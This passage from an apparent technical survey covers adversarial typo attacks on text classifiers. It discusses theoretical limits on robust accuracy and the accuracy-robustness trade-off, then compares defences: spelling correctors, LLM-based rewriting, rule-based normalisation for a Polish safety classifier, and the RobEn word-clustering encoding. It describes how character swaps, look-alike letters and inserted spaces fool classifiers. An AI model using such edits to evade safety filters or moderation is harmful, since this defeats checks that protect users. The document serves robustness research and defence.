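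A classifier that chooses its answers at random can do better than 33% here. If it picks between the two possible labels with equal probability whenever a spelling is shared, it has at least a 50% chance of being right on every version of every text. But if all three texts can become the same string, as "cat", "cot" and "cut" can all become "cet", 33% is the limit for random answers too.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, turned this into a method for any number of categories. For each text v, let q_v be the probability that the classifier answers correctly under the worst permitted edit. If differently labelled texts can all be edited into the same text, their q_v can add up to at most 1. The highest average q_v under these constraints is the exact best accuracy under attack for classifiers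 that may randomise their answers, and it can be found with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. For classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input, the exact calculation is much harder and quickly becomes impractical.

In practice, the larger groups seldom mattered. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, Dai and colleagues found 3 million conflicting groups of three and 10 million groups of four at one attack strength, but including them did not change the calculated limit. Counting pairs may therefore be good enough for text as well, although results on images cannot confirm this. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends limits of this kind from counts of errors to measures such as cross-entropy, which many classifiers minimise in training.

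### How often real examples conflict

Several groups have looked for conflicts in image data and found almost none at the usual attack strengths. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance between differently labelled images in four collections. The attacker may change the brightness of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to ε, so two such images conflict only if no pixel differs between them by more than 2ε.

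| Collection | Usual limit ε | Conflict up to (2ε) | Smallest distance in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images, including a duplicate that appears under more than one label. Restricted ImageNet also contained a few duplicates and noisy images. Apart from these exceptions, the distances all exceed 2ε, so the task does not force a loss of accuracy on the remaining images.

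A search found no published counts of conflicting pairs in text data. This is a little surprising, because the check is easy for the per-word attack and doesn't require listing the 10⁹⁷ variants of a review. Since the attacker edits each word independently, two texts conflict exactly when their labels differ, they have the same number of words, and the words at each position share a permitted spelling.

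Conflicts are probably rare among long texts. The outer letters of each word stay fixed, so two texts can conflict only if every word in one begins and ends with the same letters as its counterpart in the other. If unrelated words matched in this way one time in twenty, two unrelated ten-word reviews would match at every word about once in 10¹³ comparisons. Conflicts should therefore come almost entirely from short texts and from nearly identical ones. Datasets for paraphrase detection or natural language inference may contain more nearly identical texts, since people often write one sentence in a pair by adapting the other.

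The robust accuracy of any actual classifier also limits how many failures can be unavoidable, because no classifier can exceed the ceiling. Jones and colleagues calculated the exact robust accuracy of their best defence against the per-word attack, which averaged 71.3% over six tasks. Unavoidable failures therefore make up at most 28.7% on average, and probably far less. A certified accuracy gives the same kind of bound, but it can be much looser. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* certified 38.80% of news texts against one character edit and 13.93% against two. Conflicts probably don't explain that drop, since two news items on different topics would have to be within four character edits of each other.

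Even a count of zero conflicts would apply only to the texts counted. A test set may contain "The trial ended early" without "The trail ended early", and adding texts can create conflicts but not remove them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their images, but argue that conflicts too rare to appear in a test set can't lower test accuracy much.

### What an encoding can lose

Write z = α(x) for the code of a text x. The classifier must choose one label for each code. If P(y, z) is the probability that a text has label y and code z, choosing the label g(z) is right with probability P(g(z), z). That can't exceed the probability of the most common label for the code. Adding up over all codes gives

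$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{std}}\le\sum_z\max_y P(y,z)$$

A classifier reaches the limit by choosing the most common label every time. No change after the encoding, such as more data or a larger network, can raise this limit.

An encoding that keeps only the first and last letter of each word is perfectly stable against the per-word attack, which does not change those letters. Suppose the task consists of 100 short reviews of the form "A … film".

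| Word | Code | Favourable | Unfavourable | Right without the encoding | Right with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delightful | d…l | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| dull | d…l | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| warm | w…m | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| tedious | t…s | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| **Total** | | 55 | 45 | **100** | **80** |

"Delightful" and "dull" are many edits apart, so the task contains no conflict and R\* is 100%. The encoding gives both words the code "d…l", for which the best answer is "favourable". The classifier therefore misclassifies all 20 reviews with "dull", both on correctly spelt text and under attack.

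Merging words is harmful only when the task depends on the difference between them. "Dreadful" also becomes "d…l", but merging it with "dull" would not reduce accuracy in this task, because both words indicate an unfavourable review. Jones and colleagues give the example of an encoding that can assign 2 and 6 the same code if the classifier only needs to know whether a number is even, but not if it needs the remainder after division by 3. They wanted one encoding for many tasks, so they tried to keep all frequent words apart.

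An encoding can add conflicts, because different altered texts may receive the same code, but it can never remove one, because two texts that share an altered version also share its code. R_α is therefore never higher than R\*, and the benefit of an encoding has to come from making a robust classifier easier to train and check.

Perfect stability makes added conflicts hard to avoid. A perfectly stable encoding must give the same code to any two texts whose surfaces overlap, even if their labels agree, so all the texts in a chain of overlaps share one code. Suppose four texts form a chain in which each overlaps only with its neighbours, and the first two are favourable and the last two unfavourable. Only the middle two conflict, so some classifier is robustly right on three of the four. Under a perfectly stable encoding, all four get the same code, and no classifier can get more than two right.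 Clusters of similar words can form such chains too.

The formula is hard to apply to real data because it requires unknown probabilities. In a test set of long reviews, nearly every code occurs only once, even under a very coarse encoding, and the formula then gives 100%, which is too optimistic. Merging two words in a long review usually leaves other clues in place, but it makes each clue less reliable. A learner then needs more examples to reach the limit, so some of the accuracy an encoding loses in practice may be lost in training.

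### How training can lose accuracy that the task allows

Proving that a perfect robust classifier exists doesn't show how to find one. Yang and colleagues construct theirs by giving every input the label of the nearest class. For typos, suppose texts with different labels are always at least 2k + 1 edits apart. After k edits, a text is still closer to its own class than to any other, so the rule labels it correctly. But applying the rule requires knowing every text that could occur. A classifier trained on only a few thousand labelled reviews has to infer which differences matter in the rest.

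Adversarial training replaces training examples with altered versions that fool the current classifier. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, it reduced standard accuracy from 93.81% to 83.51%. Accuracy under attack was about 93% on the training images but only 43.51% on new ones, so the network fit the training images robustly, but that robustness didn't carry over. Three years later, Dai and colleagues found an even more basic failure. On a three-category version of CIFAR-10, at an attack strength where conflicts forced almost no errors, the trained classifier still got about 60% of the images wrong under attack. Larger networks helped little.

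Changing the training procedure can recover part of the lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one, to a robust training method called TRADES. Standard accuracy on the house numbers rose from 91.85% to 94.10%, and accuracy under attack rose from 54.37% to 62.41%. The task, images and attack were the same, so that part of the loss was avoidable. Standard accuracy was still below the 96.66% achieved by ordinary training with dropout.

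Robust training can hurt accuracy even when every added example is correct. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* with a learner that predicts a number as a weighted sum of three features. To put numbers on their example, suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the learner sees one input, (0, 0, 1), with the correct answer 1. Many weights fit, and the learner chooses those with the smallest sum of squares, which are (0, 0, 1). If we add an altered input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 1, the learner chooses (½, ½, 1) instead.

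The first weight has moved towards the truth and the second away from it. If the features are uncorrelated and the first two have mean squares λ₁ and λ₂ in ordinary data, the mean squared error changes from

$$\lambda_1\quad\text{to}\quad\tfrac14(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$$

and therefore rises whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. The learner received only correct information and became worse on ordinary inputs. One more example, (1, 0, 0) with the answer 1, would determine all three weights and bring the error to zero.

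If this explanation is right, the accuracy lost to robust training should shrink as the data grow, and on CIFAR-10 it did. Raghunathan and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no further human labels. They used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 additional images, then applied robust training to these and the originals together.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Attack accuracy |
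|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with the extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with the extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images recovered about half of the 11.2 points of accuracy lost with TRADES. The fairer comparison is with ordinary training on the same images, which is still 6.7 points more accurate. Robust training evidently does not always lower accuracy, however. Against attacks that rotate and shift the picture, it slightly raised standard accuracy, from 94.6% to 95.0%, even without extra images.

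More data may not always be a practical remedy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks in which one fragile feature always reveals the label. Sturdier features also determine the label, but by a rule that differs from task to task. Every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple learner reaches 100% standard accuracy by using the fragile feature. Yet any learning method averages below 51% robust accuracy across the family. The construction is artificial, but it shows that a robust classifier is not necessarily learnable, even when one exists and ordinary learning works well.

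### Why theorems about the trade-off disagree

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) describes a task in which high standard accuracy rules out high robust accuracy. One feature equals the label, except in a small share of cases where it is randomly flipped. Many other features are each weakly correlated with the label, with values that scatter around r for one label and around −r for the other. Together, these weak features identify the label almost perfectly, but an attacker who can shift every feature by 2r can make them all indicate the wrong label. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore them and rely on the first feature. If that feature is flipped in 5% of cases, robustness lowers standard accuracy by about five points, however much data is available.

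Yang and colleagues don't dispute the theorem, only its relevance to images. In that task, the values for the two labels scatter without limit and so overlap, and the argument requires an attacker strong enough to bridge the distance between the two averages. The images they measured are much further apart than typical attacks can reach. Bhagoji and colleagues found a further condition in a related model with overlapping classes. If the attacker's limit has the same geometry as the natural scatter of the data, the same classifier is best with and without an attacker. The trade-off appears only when the two differ. (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, also prove a trade-off, but for sensitivity to shifts in the overall statistics of the data, not for worst-case edits to single inputs.)

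In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) question the other arguments' assumption that a permitted change never alters the right answer. They altered handwritten digits within the usual kind of limit until people read a different digit. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Within that limit, it agreed with human readers on 60% of the digits altered by a program and 12% of those altered by people. The proof was sound, but for many of these images it guaranteed an answer that had become wrong.

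This result is compatible with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, because they compared only images in the collection. At a limit of 0.3, no two MNIST training images of different digits conflict, since the closest such pair is 0.737 apart, more than twice the limit. Tramèr and colleagues still changed the digit that people saw in 21% of their automatic attempts within that limit, but the altered images weren't in the collection. A count of conflicting pairs can therefore miss permitted changes that alter the meaning, and the same would be true of text.

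The main assumptions compare as follows.

| Work | Assumption | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | The attacker can make the classes overlap | A trade-off remains even with unlimited data |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Some permitted changes alter the right answer | A robust classifier is wrong on those inputs |
| Yang and colleagues | Different classes are at least twice the attack limit apart | A perfect robust classifier exists |
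| Raghunathan and colleagues | Permitted changes never alter the answer, and the model can represent the true rule | The loss comes from limited data |

The texts and the permitted edits determine which of these cases applies to adversarial typos. Long film reviews under the per-word attack are probably like the well-separated images, so a large loss of accuracy on them would suggest a problem with the encoding or the training. Short texts with a Levenshtein limit of 10 are closer to the overlapping classes of Tsipras and colleagues. The problem that Tramèr and colleagues describe arises in tasks where a single word decides the label, for example when an edit changes "Tom" to "Tim".

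The rule from the experiment with CLIP forbids edits that create a new English word. Under this rule, the attacker can no longer turn "trial" into "trail", so neither sentence lies in the other's surface. Both words can still become "tril", so the sentences remain a conflicting pair and no classifier can be robustly right on both. But a classifier can now be robustly right on one and correct on the other as written. For this pair, robustness no longer has to reduce standard accuracy, although the ceiling on robust accuracy is unchanged.

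## Correcting the spelling before classification

A developer can put a spelling corrector in front of a classifier, so that "beuatiful" becomes "beautiful" before the classifier receives it. If W is the corrector and C the classifier, the defended system is f(x) = C(W(x)). The corrector is an encoding whose codes are readable English, and like any encoding it can give the same code to texts that should get different labels.

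Pruthi and colleagues built a defence in 2019 that corrects spelling before classification. They trained the corrector and the classifier separately, so one corrector can protect several classifiers. The corrector can be trained on any correctly spelt text, without labelled examples, because a program can add the typos.

### A network that ignores the order of the inner letters

The corrector extends a 2017 design called a semi-character network. For each word, the network receives the first letter, the last letter and the count of each letter in between, but not the order of those letters.

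| Spelling | First | Inner letters, in any order | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | b | a e f i t u u | l |
| beuatiful (swap) | b | a e f i t u u | l |
| beutiful (drop) | b | e f i t u u | l |
| beauxtiful (add) | b | a e f i t u u x | l |

Swapping two inner letters leaves this description unchanged, so it can't change the network's output. The other edits change one or two of the counts, and the network has to learn that such differences rarely matter. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews with random typos. The network reads the whole sentence in both directions and predicts the intended word at each position. Because "trial" and "trail" have the same description, the network can only use the neighbouring words to tell them apart.

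### What to do with an unknown word

The network can output only the 10,000 words in its vocabulary, and 5.25% of the words in the test reviews never occurred in the training reviews. The system therefore needs a fallback for when the network outputs "unknown", as it might if an attacker changed "Hitchcock" to "Hitchock" and "Hitchcock" were not in the vocabulary. Pruthi and colleagues compared three fallbacks.

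The pass-through fallback gives the classifier the misspelling "Hitchock" unchanged. The neutral fallback replaces it with a word such as "a", which is about equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews. The background fallback uses a second network, which has a vocabulary of 78,000 words and was trained on 54,000 other film reviews. This network may recover "Hitchcock" or produce a different word.

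The second network alone gets 8.7% of the words wrong, compared with 6.9% for the two networks together. It has more words to choose from, and the word frequencies in its training reviews differ from those in the test reviews.

### Results on film reviews

The table gives BERT's accuracy, in per cent, on reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. After the Deadline is an open-source spelling checker that takes context into account.

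| Defence | No attack | Swap | Drop | Add | Wrong key | Any one edit | Any two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 46.2 | 54.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Data augmentation | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.7 | 43.6 | 57.7 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 60.1 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| After the Deadline | 89.0 | 84.5 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Network, pass-through | 89.8 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 75.3 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
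| Network, background | 89.3 | 89.1 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Network, neutral | 88.3 | 88.3 | 81.1 | 78.0 | 78.8 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The one-edit figures are robust accuracies, and the two-edit figures are upper bounds.

The neutral fallback raises BERT's accuracy after one edit from 45.8% to 75.0% but lowers its standard accuracy by two points. The background fallback lowers standard accuracy by one point and reaches 73.0% after one edit. After two edits, its accuracy is half a point below the neutral fallback's. A developer who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the background fallback.

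With the neutral fallback, accuracy under swaps is exactly the same as with no attack, as expected from the network's design. With pass-through, swaps still lower accuracy somewhat because unknown words reach BERT with their letters swapped.

Retraining BERT helped much less, whether on randomly misspelt reviews (data augmentation) or on misspelt reviews that fooled its current version (adversarial training). Against two edits, both methods did worse than no defence. The retrained models made few errors in training but failed against attacks on new words. A likely reason is that a corrector is trained with the correct spelling of every word, while a classifier gets only one label per review and has to learn from it that "beuatiful" means "beautiful".

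Pruthi and colleagues ran the same one-edit attack on classifiers with other types of input.

| Input to the classifier | No attack or defence | Any one edit, no defence | Any one edit, neutral fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 63.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 61.5% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 55.2% |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 75.0% |

Without a defence, the word-level classifier lost 20.6 points, the character-level one 37.7 and BERT 44.5, because an attacker has more distinct inputs to try against characters and subwords. Added letters did the most harm to all four classifiers and swaps the least, which fits this explanation, since there are far more ways to add a letter than to swap two. The corrector removes most of these extra options, and BERT then becomes the most accurate of the four under attack. (BERT also differs from the others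 in size and training, so only the first three rows are a close comparison.)

### Why the most accurate corrector was not the most robust

A corrector can make few mistakes and still leave an attacker plenty to work with. Pruthi and colleagues measured this with a quantity they call sensitivity. Take the n permitted misspellings of a text, run each through the corrector, and count how many different inputs reach the classifier. Sensitivity is that count divided by n, averaged over texts:

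$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\#\{W(\tilde{x}_1),\dots,W(\tilde{x}_n)\}}{n}\right]$$

Here # counts distinct outputs, and two outputs are distinct only if the classifier receives them as different inputs.

Sensitivity and mistakes can diverge. For example, an attacker can make 214 spellings from "beautiful" by swapping, dropping or adding an inner letter. Suppose the network corrects 200 of them, turns four into "bountiful" and outputs "unknown" for the other ten, and the background network then corrects six of those ten and turns the other four into four different rare words.

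| Fallback | Wrong corrections | Distinct inputs to BERT | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 14 | 3 | 1.4% |
| Background | 8 | 6 | 2.8% |
| Pass-through | 14 | 12 | 5.6% |

The background fallback makes the fewest mistakes in this example, but it gives the attacker four extra wrong words to try. The attack succeeds if any of them changes the classifier's answer.

The measurements show the same conflict. The tests used all four kinds of edit, and the last two columns give accuracy after any one edit.

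| Fallback | Words wrong | Sensitivity, word-level | Sensitivity, character or subword | Accuracy, word-level | Accuracy, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2% | 11.3% | 30.3% | 63.2% | 68.0% |
| Background | 6.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Neutral | 10.6% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 63.2% | 75.0% |

With the word-level classifier, the background fallback leaves the fewest wrong words but has the highest sensitivity and the lowest accuracy, only one point above no defence. Pass-through does as well as the neutral fallback there, because a word-level classifier treats all unlisted strings as the same unknown word. With BERT, accuracy is higher the lower the fallback's sensitivity. Three fallbacks are a small sample, however, and low sensitivity alone does not make a corrector useful. A corrector that turned every text into "a" would have the lowest possible sensitivity, but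 it would remove all the information the classifier needs.

Sensitivity is also a poor guide to which kind of edit does the most harm. With the neutral fallback, it is 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for added letters, although added letters do more harm. "Beautiful" has six possible swaps, so sensitivity is 17% even if all six produce the same output. It has 201 possible additions, so two different outputs give a sensitivity of only 1%.

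### Correctly spelt names that the corrector overwrites

The corrector also adds errors to text that nobody has attacked. Swaps don't change the network's input, so it should get correctly spelt words wrong as often as swapped ones, which is 8.7% of the time with the neutral fallback. A classifier can still judge film reviews despite these errors because most reviews contain several clues to the writer's opinion.

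Paraphrase detection is less forgiving. Pruthi and colleagues retrained the corrector for this task and tested BERT on 200 pairs of sentences.

| Defence | No attack | Any one edit | Any two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 60.0% | 31.0% |
| After the Deadline | 89.9% | 75.8% | 61.6% |
| Network, pass-through | 89.0% | 84.5% | 81.5% |
| Network, neutral | 84.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The neutral fallback lowered standard accuracy by five points because it overwrote correctly spelt names. If neither name is in the vocabulary, "Kowalski hired Okafor" and "Okafor hired Kowalski" both become "a hired a", so the classifier cannot distinguish the two sentences.

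Most of this loss comes from the encoding. The loss was avoidable, since the pass-through version kept the full 89.0% on the same pairs and was also more accurate after one edit. Part of it may come from training, because BERT learned the task separately from the corrector and may have seen few sentences in which "a" stands for a name. Training BERT on corrected sentences would show how much of the lost accuracy can be recovered.

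The five-point drop is a net loss of ten answers out of 200 pairs. Each accuracy on its own has a margin of error of four or five points, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain, but the overwritten names make a real loss plausible. The neutral fallback got two more pairs right than pass-through under two edits and four fewer under one, which did not justify the loss on this task.

### Whether the attacked reviews kept their meaning

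In the check with human readers, 48 of 50 attacked reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones. A difference of one review is no evidence that the attack changes meaning, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. The true share of attacked reviews that lose their sentiment could be from about 0.5% to 14%.

The main result would hold even at the upper end of that range. One edit lowered BERT's accuracy by 44.5 points. If the edit had changed the meaning of 14% of the reviews behind that loss, about six of those points should not count as errors, and 38 would remain. But the check covered only film reviews, and the paper does not report how many readers took part.

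### Correctors since 2019

The 2019 results depend heavily on the limits placed on the attacker. When Jones and colleagues later let the attacker make an edit in every word, accuracy with this kind of corrector averaged 35.3%. *BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) found that such correctors also did badly on look-alike characters, phonetic spellings and missing spaces.

Their own corrector needs no training on typos. It rates each dictionary word w by its closeness to the misspelling w̃ and by how well it fits the surrounding words c, according to BERT. It then multiplies the two probabilities:

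$$P(w\mid\tilde{w},c)\propto P(w\mid\tilde{w})\,P(w\mid c)$$

Keller and colleagues report that this method sometimes restored sentences better than crowd-workers who had seen three examples. They evaluated the restored text rather than a classifier's answers, so the result does not show how the method would affect standard accuracy.

More recent systems ask a large language model to rewrite the text. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) reports an average accuracy improvement of over 65% under attack. On unaltered text, though, these models tend to over-correct. *Chinese Spelling Correction* (2025), a survey, notes that they often replace uncommon but correct expressions with more common ones. In one of its examples, a model had to repair a single character in "graduation party" and produced "birthday party" instead. *LMSpell* (2025), which presents a spelling correction toolkit, shows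 a model adding the word "public" to a sentence that didn't contain it. These changes resemble the overwritten names but are harder to detect, because the result reads naturally and contains no sign that anything is missing.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether correcting the spelling helps language models answer questions (*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, 2026). They put random typos into 10% of the words and gave the questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The table converts their percentages into correct answers out of 100.

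| Input | Yes/no questions, wrong keys | Yes/no questions, swaps | Maths, wrong keys | Maths, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No typos | 83 | 83 | 81 | 81 |
| Typos, uncorrected | 73 | 73 | 65 | 67 |
| Typos, spelling checker | 76 | 72 | 67 | 63 |
| Typos, repaired by the model itself | 13 | 11 | 73 | 67 |

The spelling checker's effects are small enough to be due to chance. When the model repaired its own input, it rewrote passages that the yes/no questions depended on, and accuracy fell sharply. Using a larger, 70-billion-parameter model from the same family as the rewriter raised accuracy from 72 to 80 on yes/no questions with wrong-key typos, but made no difference in the other three conditions. The typos were random, so an attacker who chose them could do more harm. Newer models may correct typos better than these two.

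Zhu and colleagues also built a corrector that looks for suspicious word fragments and replaces them with dictionary words. It restored the original word 67–70% of the time but produced no significant gain in any of eight tests. They argue that a wrong but fluent word does more harm than a fragment, which is at least a sign of an error. The background fallback has a similar weakness. For some typos, no corrector could do better. If a wrong key turns 40 into 50, for example, the result is still a valid number. Such errors are inherent in the task, because the altered text is also correct but has a different answer.

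Training the classifier on corrected text removes one possible source of accuracy loss. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, did this with an ordinary spelling corrector and a program that splits words that have run together. Their tables show mixed results, although they say the extra processing consistently improved detection. On unattacked emails from a later period than the training emails, accuracy rose for nine of fifteen classifiers and fell for six. The best classifier reached 95.37% without correction, and the best with correction reached 94.82%. Correction may have lowered accuracy in some cases by removing misspellings, which have long been a sign of phishing. Sperduti and Moreo similarly note that correction can erase dialect even when a task depends on it, and that some words have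 more than one correct spelling, such as "labor" and "labour".

The results of Kulal and colleagues look much better under attack. An attack program fooled one classifier on 431 phishing emails, and the classifier caught 406 of them after their spelling was corrected. But the program had searched for edits that fooled the classifier without the corrector in place. Pruthi and colleagues set a harder test by attacking the classifier and corrector together. Kulal and colleagues' attack tables also give identical results for one classifier under two different attacks, so the detailed figures should be read with caution.

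Some designs limit the damage by correcting less. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) generates several corrected versions of a sentence and keeps only the changes that enough of them share. This reduced over-correction, but a strict threshold may leave real errors in place. The opposite approach maps every input to the nearest entry on a short list. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies robots that follow written instructions, rates this the strongest of the preprocessing defences it considers. But it may change a valid instruction that isn't on the list into a different one.

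*Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, uses fixed rules instead of guessing the intended word. The rules turn Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes into Latin letters, remove spaces inserted within words and change digits back into the letters they stand for, while leaving web addresses and real numbers alone. On 520 prompts, look-alike letters changed 5.5% of the classifier's decisions, and the rules reduced this to zero. For inserted spaces, the share fell from 10.0% to 2.4%. The rules deliberately do not restore missing accents, which would often require a guess. Without its accent, the Polish word for "court" (sąd) is spelt like the word for "orchard" (sad). As in the phishing experiment, the attacks did not adapt to the defence, so the figures don't show how the rules would fare against an attacker looking for substitutions the rules miss.

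## How robust encodings group words

A spelling corrector has to predict which word the writer meant, and an attacker can look for misspellings that it corrects to the wrong word. In 2020, Jones and colleagues built a defence called RobEn, short for "robust encodings", that avoids this prediction. It sorts English words into groups that typos could confuse and replaces every word in a group with the same code. If "at" and "aunt" belong to one group, an attacker gains nothing by writing "aut". But the classifier then can't distinguish "at" from "aunt", even in text that nobody has attacked.

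The defended classifier has two parts, a fixed encoding α and a classifier g that receives only the code:

$$f_\alpha(x)=g(\alpha(x))$$

A developer trains g in the ordinary way on the encoded labelled texts, with no misspelt examples. Any kind of classifier can serve as g, and Jones and colleagues used BERT. All the protection comes from α, so a developer can build the encoding once and reuse it. Jones and colleagues built theirs from general English text and used it unchanged for six tasks, but they retrained the comparison spelling corrector for each task.

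The encoding handles each word separately. If π(w) is the code of a single word w, the code of a text with L words is

$$\alpha(x)=(\pi(x_1),\dots,\pi(x_L))$$

### From spellings to codes

The vocabulary consists of the 100,000 most frequent words in the Corpus of Contemporary American English that also occur in GloVe, a published collection of word vectors. The construction then has five steps.

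1. Connect two vocabulary words with an edge if they share a typo, meaning that some spelling is a permitted edit of both.
2. Divide the vocabulary into clusters.
3. Give every word in a cluster the same code, namely the cluster's most frequent word.
4. Give a string outside the vocabulary the code of the most frequent vocabulary word that it could be a typo of.
5. Give every remaining string a single code for "unknown".

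The second step is the hard one. In the doctoral thesis *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (2020), Jia, one of RobEn's designers, explains that which words share a code matters much more than what the code looks like. A classifier trained from scratch could work with arbitrary numbers, but BERT has already learned a lot about English words, and using real words as codes lets it apply that knowledge. For unknown strings, Jones and colleagues used the marker that stood for a hidden word in BERT's original training.

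The fourth step needs a rule because one typo can come from several words. Jones and colleagues illustrate this with "at", "about", "aunt", "abrupt" and "abet". Suppose these words make up 60%, 30%, 5%, 3% and 2% of all words (these frequencies are invented). The typos in their diagram then get the following codes.

| Typo | Could come from | Gets the code of |
|---|---|---|
| aut | at, aunt | at |
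| aet | at, abet | at |
| auet | aunt, abet | aunt |
| abot | about, abet | about |
| aboupt | about, abrupt | about |

If "aet" had the code of "abet" instead, an attacker could change the code of "at", which is thirty times as common, by misspelling it as "aet". Using the most frequent word's code confines the damage to rare words.

The rule also affects text without typos. A correctly spelt surname that is outside the vocabulary but one edit away from a listed word gets that word's code.

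### Connected components

The first version of RobEn maximizes stability. For every permitted spelling of a word to get the same code, any two words that share a typo must be in the same cluster. "At" must go with "abet" because both can be misspelled as "aet", "abet" with "about" because of "abot", and "about" with "abrupt" because of "aboupt", so all these words get the code "at". Each cluster is therefore a connected component, which contains all the words linked by a chain of shared typos.

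Short words are affected most, because any two words of two to four letters with the same first and last letters share a typo. "Film" and "from" can both become "fiom", by replacing the "l" in one and the "r" in the other. All the short words that begin with "f" and end with "m" therefore belong to one component, and the encoding replaces "film" with "from" in every review. This does little harm, because the word "film" is weak evidence of whether a review is positive. Grouping "bad" with "bold" is more harmful, and these words share a component because both can become "bald".

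If "A bad film" and "A bold film" have different labels, they are a conflicting pair with or without the encoding, so that second merger doesn't create the conflict. Perfect stability can still reduce accuracy further. An unrestricted classifier might tell "bad" from "good" in most texts and lose accuracy only on the confusable spellings, while the encoding merges "bad" with "bold" in every text, attacked or not.

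### Balancing stability and fidelity

The second version, agglomerative clustering, allows a little instability to keep more words apart. It needs one score for stability and another for how well it keeps words apart.

For stability, let B_π(w) be the set of codes that an attacker can produce from a word w, and let ρ(w) be the word's share of all words in the corpus:

$$B_\pi(w)=\{\pi(\tilde w):\tilde w\in B(w)\}$$

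$$\mathrm{Stab}(C)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|$$

Here C is the division into clusters and N is the size of the vocabulary. Stab is the negative of the average number of codes an attacker can reach from a word. Its best possible value is −1, when every word has one reachable code. Unlike Pruthi and colleagues' sensitivity measure, Stab doesn't divide by the number of misspellings.

For fidelity, Jones and colleagues represent word i by a list of N numbers, v_i, with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. They represent a cluster C_j by the average of its words, weighted by frequency:

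$$\mu_j=\frac{\sum_{w_i\in C_j}\rho(w_i)\,v_i}{\sum_{w_i\in C_j}\rho(w_i)}$$

The weights reflect what happens in training. If "at" and "abet" share a code, nearly every example containing that code was originally an "at", so the classifier learns to treat the code as "at" and does badly on the few texts with "abet". The fidelity score adds up how far each word lies from its cluster's average, where c(i) is the cluster of word i:

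$$\mathrm{Fid}(C)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

This simplifies. Take a cluster whose words have frequencies p₁, p₂ and so on, with total P. The squared distance from word i to the average is 1 − 2pᵢ/P + Σp²/P². Multiplying by pᵢ and adding up over the cluster gives the fidelity that the cluster loses:

$$P-\frac{2\sum p^2}{P}+\frac{\sum p^2}{P}=P-\frac{\sum p^2}{P}$$

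The result is the probability that a word drawn at random from the corpus belongs to this cluster and that a second word, drawn from the same cluster with probability proportional to its frequency, is different from the first. A cluster with a single word contributes 0, so Fid is 0 when every word has its own code.

The final score combines the two, with a weight γ between 0 and 1:

$$\Phi(C)=\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C)$$

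The aim is to maximize Φ. At γ = 0, only stability counts, so the best clusters are the connected components. At γ = 1, only fidelity counts, so every word gets its own cluster. Jones and colleagues used γ = 0.3 for all six tasks because it gave the highest robust accuracy on a separate set of film reviews.

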